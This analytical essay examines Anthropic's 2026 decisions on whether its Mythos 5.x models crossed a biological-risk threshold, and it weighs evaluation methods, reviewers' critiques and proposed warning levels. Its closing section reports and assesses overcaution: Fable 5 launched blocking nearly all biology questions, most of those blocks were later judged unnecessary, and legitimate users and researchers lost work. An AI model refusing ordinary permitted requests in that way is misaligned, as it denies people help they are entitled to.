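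Fable 5 is the version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 for general use, with more restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) states that the company's assessments show the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Those assessments included no published laboratory trial. They may justify the company's belief, but a decision to treat a model as dangerous is not further evidence that it is.

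Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, although the evidence was mixed. In a computer-based test of biological design, the model's average score was above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic considers results like this necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It based its decision mainly on feedback from people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had original ideas and tended to go along with weak questions. It sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and its plans could ignore limits on space or staff that the user had specified.

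Most of these people had used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, though it also saw them in the finished model. That difference would make the finished model look less capable than it is, which favours the conclusion that it did not cross the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem modestly reduces its confidence.

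In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to produce scientific plans. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 in a comparable exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged what was new and which details mattered.

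Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it became dangerous. Both points seem right. Estimates of working days can show progress from one model to the next, but without a stated limit, no one can tell from them when progress should lead to different safeguards.

| Date | Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
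|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out serious help for people with basic training | Added Level 3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | It had no definitive evidence of serious help for novices | Treated the model as High and added safeguards |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model had reached an early-warning level | Added protections as a precaution |
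| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | Applied protections for CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 but much less clearly | Expanded its biology safeguards |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 with some uncertainty | Kept the expanded safeguards |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 | Restricted biology in the public version and offered vetted organisations the other |

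### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Their main complaint was that the decision depended on the impressions of very few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had assessed the chemical risk. Two thought the model was as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. One more reviewer on either side could have changed the overall impression.

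According to Anthropic, no expert has yet rated any of its models as highly as a world-leading specialist, but how reassuring this is depends on how many experts took part. If there were ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would give that rating is about 26%. This bound assumes the ten were typical of the experts an attacker might resemble.

The reviewers also suspected that the biological design test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two or three hours, and the reviewers estimated that their time was worth two to ten times as much as the model's computing budget. Anthropic's own results give this some support. In another version of the test, Mythos 5.1 had a larger budget and could study earlier attempts, and it improved on every measure, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the budget. The suspicion doesn't overturn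 the decision on CB-2, because Anthropic did not base that decision on a low score in this test.

The reviewers' most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. Outside experts had helped test the model and grade plans, but they had not judged whether the evidence as a whole supported the company's conclusion. For the risk that AI might speed up AI research, Anthropic had given METR access to the model and published METR's findings. The reviewers wanted at least one outside group to see the unpublished biological data and state its own conclusion, as SecureBio had done for a recent Anthropic risk report.

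An outside assessor would help most with judgements that the public can't reproduce, such as whether a flaw in a plan was fatal, which only someone who has seen the plan can say. Assessors would help less with benchmark arithmetic, which anyone can check. They would still have to keep dangerous details secret, so the public would be trusting the assessor instead of the company, which is an improvement if the assessor does not profit from releasing the model.

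### Why it is easier to deny a threshold than to show it

One criticism of the Mythos 5 decision is that it is easier to support the conclusion that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 than the conclusion that it has. Showing that a model has crossed it requires evidence that the model could replace an expert through every stage of a weapon's development, which evaluators can't collect directly because nobody may run the full test. But they can deny that it has crossed by finding just one important thing the model can't do, or perhaps can't yet be shown to do. Evaluators acting in good faith could therefore keep concluding "not crossed" as models improve.

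Suppose that a model must have five abilities to cross the threshold, and that evaluators treat them as independent. As with the five-step project earlier, evaluators who are 90% sure that the model has each ability can be only 59% sure that it has all five. To be 90% sure of all five, they would need to be about 98% sure of each. But if they are 90% sure that it lacks one particular ability, they can be at least 90% sure that it falls short of the threshold.

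The same arithmetic can make a rule-out standard far too easy to meet. If evaluators know nothing about the five abilities and give each a 50% chance, multiplying the figures gives a 3% chance that the model has all five. A company with a 5% limit could then claim to have ruled out the danger without any evidence. The mistake is treating the abilities as independent. A model that is good at one is usually good at the others, and if they always went together, the correct figure would be 50%.

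Part of the asymmetry is legitimate. If replacing an expert requires all five abilities, a model that lacks one can't do it, so seeing it fail at any of them is evidence of safety. The objection is much stronger when evaluators haven't tested an ability, because the missing result leaves a gap in the case for danger but isn't evidence of safety.

Anthropic's decision was better founded than the criticism might suggest, because it had observed weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it called "disqualifying" for CB-2. It is still unclear how these weaknesses would affect a real team, and any that the team could make up for should count less than the rest. CB-2 concerns well-resourced groups, and Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. It also reports that better prompting and software reduced some of the problems, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

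Despite the asymmetry, Anthropic expanded the safeguards on Mythos 5 without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2. Company B did much the same in the earlier example, but it had publicly set its lower threshold of 5%. Anthropic had not committed in advance to a level below CB-2 at which it would add these protections. Outsiders could see its decision, but they could not predict whether it would decide the same way under more commercial pressure.

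### Warning levels between the thresholds

The same critique proposes that companies keep thresholds like CB-2 as red lines, but add warning levels below them based on things they can measure. Each level would concern one obstacle to building a weapon, and knowledge might be kept separate from practical execution. The trigger for a level might be how long people in an uplift trial take to finish a task, or how often a human has to correct the model. The company would announce each trigger beforehand, along with the protections it requires.

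Partial evidence would then lead to a partial response. If a model reached a warning level, the company would have to explain why it should not add protections, rather than wait for proof that the model could overcome every obstacle. Google's early-warning level already works somewhat like this, but it marks progress towards a single threshold rather than tracking separate obstacles.

The working-day estimates show how a trigger might work. If Anthropic had set the warning level at a two-day exercise replacing ten days of work, Mythos 5.2 would have reached it, with an estimate of 15 days, and Opus 5.5 would not have, with 8.4. Everyone could have known the consequence of reaching that level before the exercise began. But the figures are graders' estimates, and a company that disliked the consequence could look for graders who would give lower ones.

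Small trial groups also make results less reliable. In Anthropic's virology planning trials, plans written with Claude Opus 4.5 had an average of 5.6 critical failures, while those written with the newer Opus 4.6 had 6.6. If an average below six triggered extra protections, the older model would need them and its successor would not. Larger trials would reduce such reversals but cost more, and the company would still need a rule for models it hasn't tested this way. Treating a missing result as a warning would give the company a reason to run the trial, whereas treating it as a pass would again let missing evidence count as evidence of safety.

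More warning levels also mean more false alarms. If a company had ten independent warning levels, and a harmless model had a 5% chance of reaching each one, it would reach at least one about 40% of the time. The company could require a model to reach two or three levels before adding costly protections, but it might then miss a model that removed one decisive obstacle. Choosing the levels well requires knowing which obstacles stop attackers, but experts disagree about this and public evidence on it is weakest. The proposal does not define the levels, and a company would probably have to keep some of them secret.

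Warning levels can still be useful despite these difficulties. A badly placed trigger does little damage if the response is minor, such as another test or an outside review. The case for automatic triggers is weaker when the response would keep legitimate researchers from using a model.

### What the biology blocks cost

That drawback became visible with Fable 5. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and sent blocked requests to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports user complaints ranging from sessions that stopped mid-task to a joke that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

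On 7 August Anthropic announced changes that, in its testing, reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should see far fewer blocks, and health professionals can get more help with clinical work. The company continued to block requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

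The 85% figure is a reduction in blocks, so it doesn't directly show how many legitimate questions Anthropic had refused. But if the new version still catches everything Anthropic wants it to catch, at least 85% of the original blocks were unnecessary by the company's later standard. The remaining 15% may include many more legitimate requests, particularly from scientists whose ordinary work looks dangerous. The figure also weights every block equally. A researcher who can't use the model at all has lost more than someone who gets a weaker answer about a blood test, but the reduction helped the researcher least.

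Anthropic says it knew at launch that the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users. It preferred them to delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months while it built something more precise. That choice can be reasonable even if nearly all the blocked questions were harmless. Suppose the broad restrictions cause a loss of 40 if the model is harmless, compared with 10 for the more precise safeguards in the earlier loss table, and prevent just as much harm. They would then be better than no safeguards if the probability of serious help was above about 4.3%, compared with 1.1% for the more precise safeguards, and better than withholding the model if it was below about 33%.

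Anthropic believed that the model could give significant uplift, so it presumably put the probability well above 4.3%. Someone who put it at 2% would consider the launch restrictions excessive but could support the narrower ones that replaced them. Counting blocked questions can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how likely the danger is.

The August change looks like a precaution that the company adjusted as intended. Anthropic started with broad restrictions, narrowed them within about two months, and kept the ones it considered most important. This also fits the reasoning it gave for protecting Opus 4 early, that learning from use would help it reduce the inconvenience to customers. But the company had only learned to distinguish harmless questions better, not that the model was less dangerous, and the change wasn't based on any laboratory result. The episode is good evidence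 that the first restrictions covered too much, but little evidence about whether Anthropic was too cautious in restricting the model at all.

The safeguards' effect on professional researchers is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a recently expanded programme through which organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. If approval is quick and small laboratories can get it, most of the remaining burden may be paperwork. If it is slow or favours well-known institutions, the safeguards could hold back useful research in ways that a count of blocked questions would not show. Measuring this would require tracking the applicants, including those Anthropic turned down and those who gave up.
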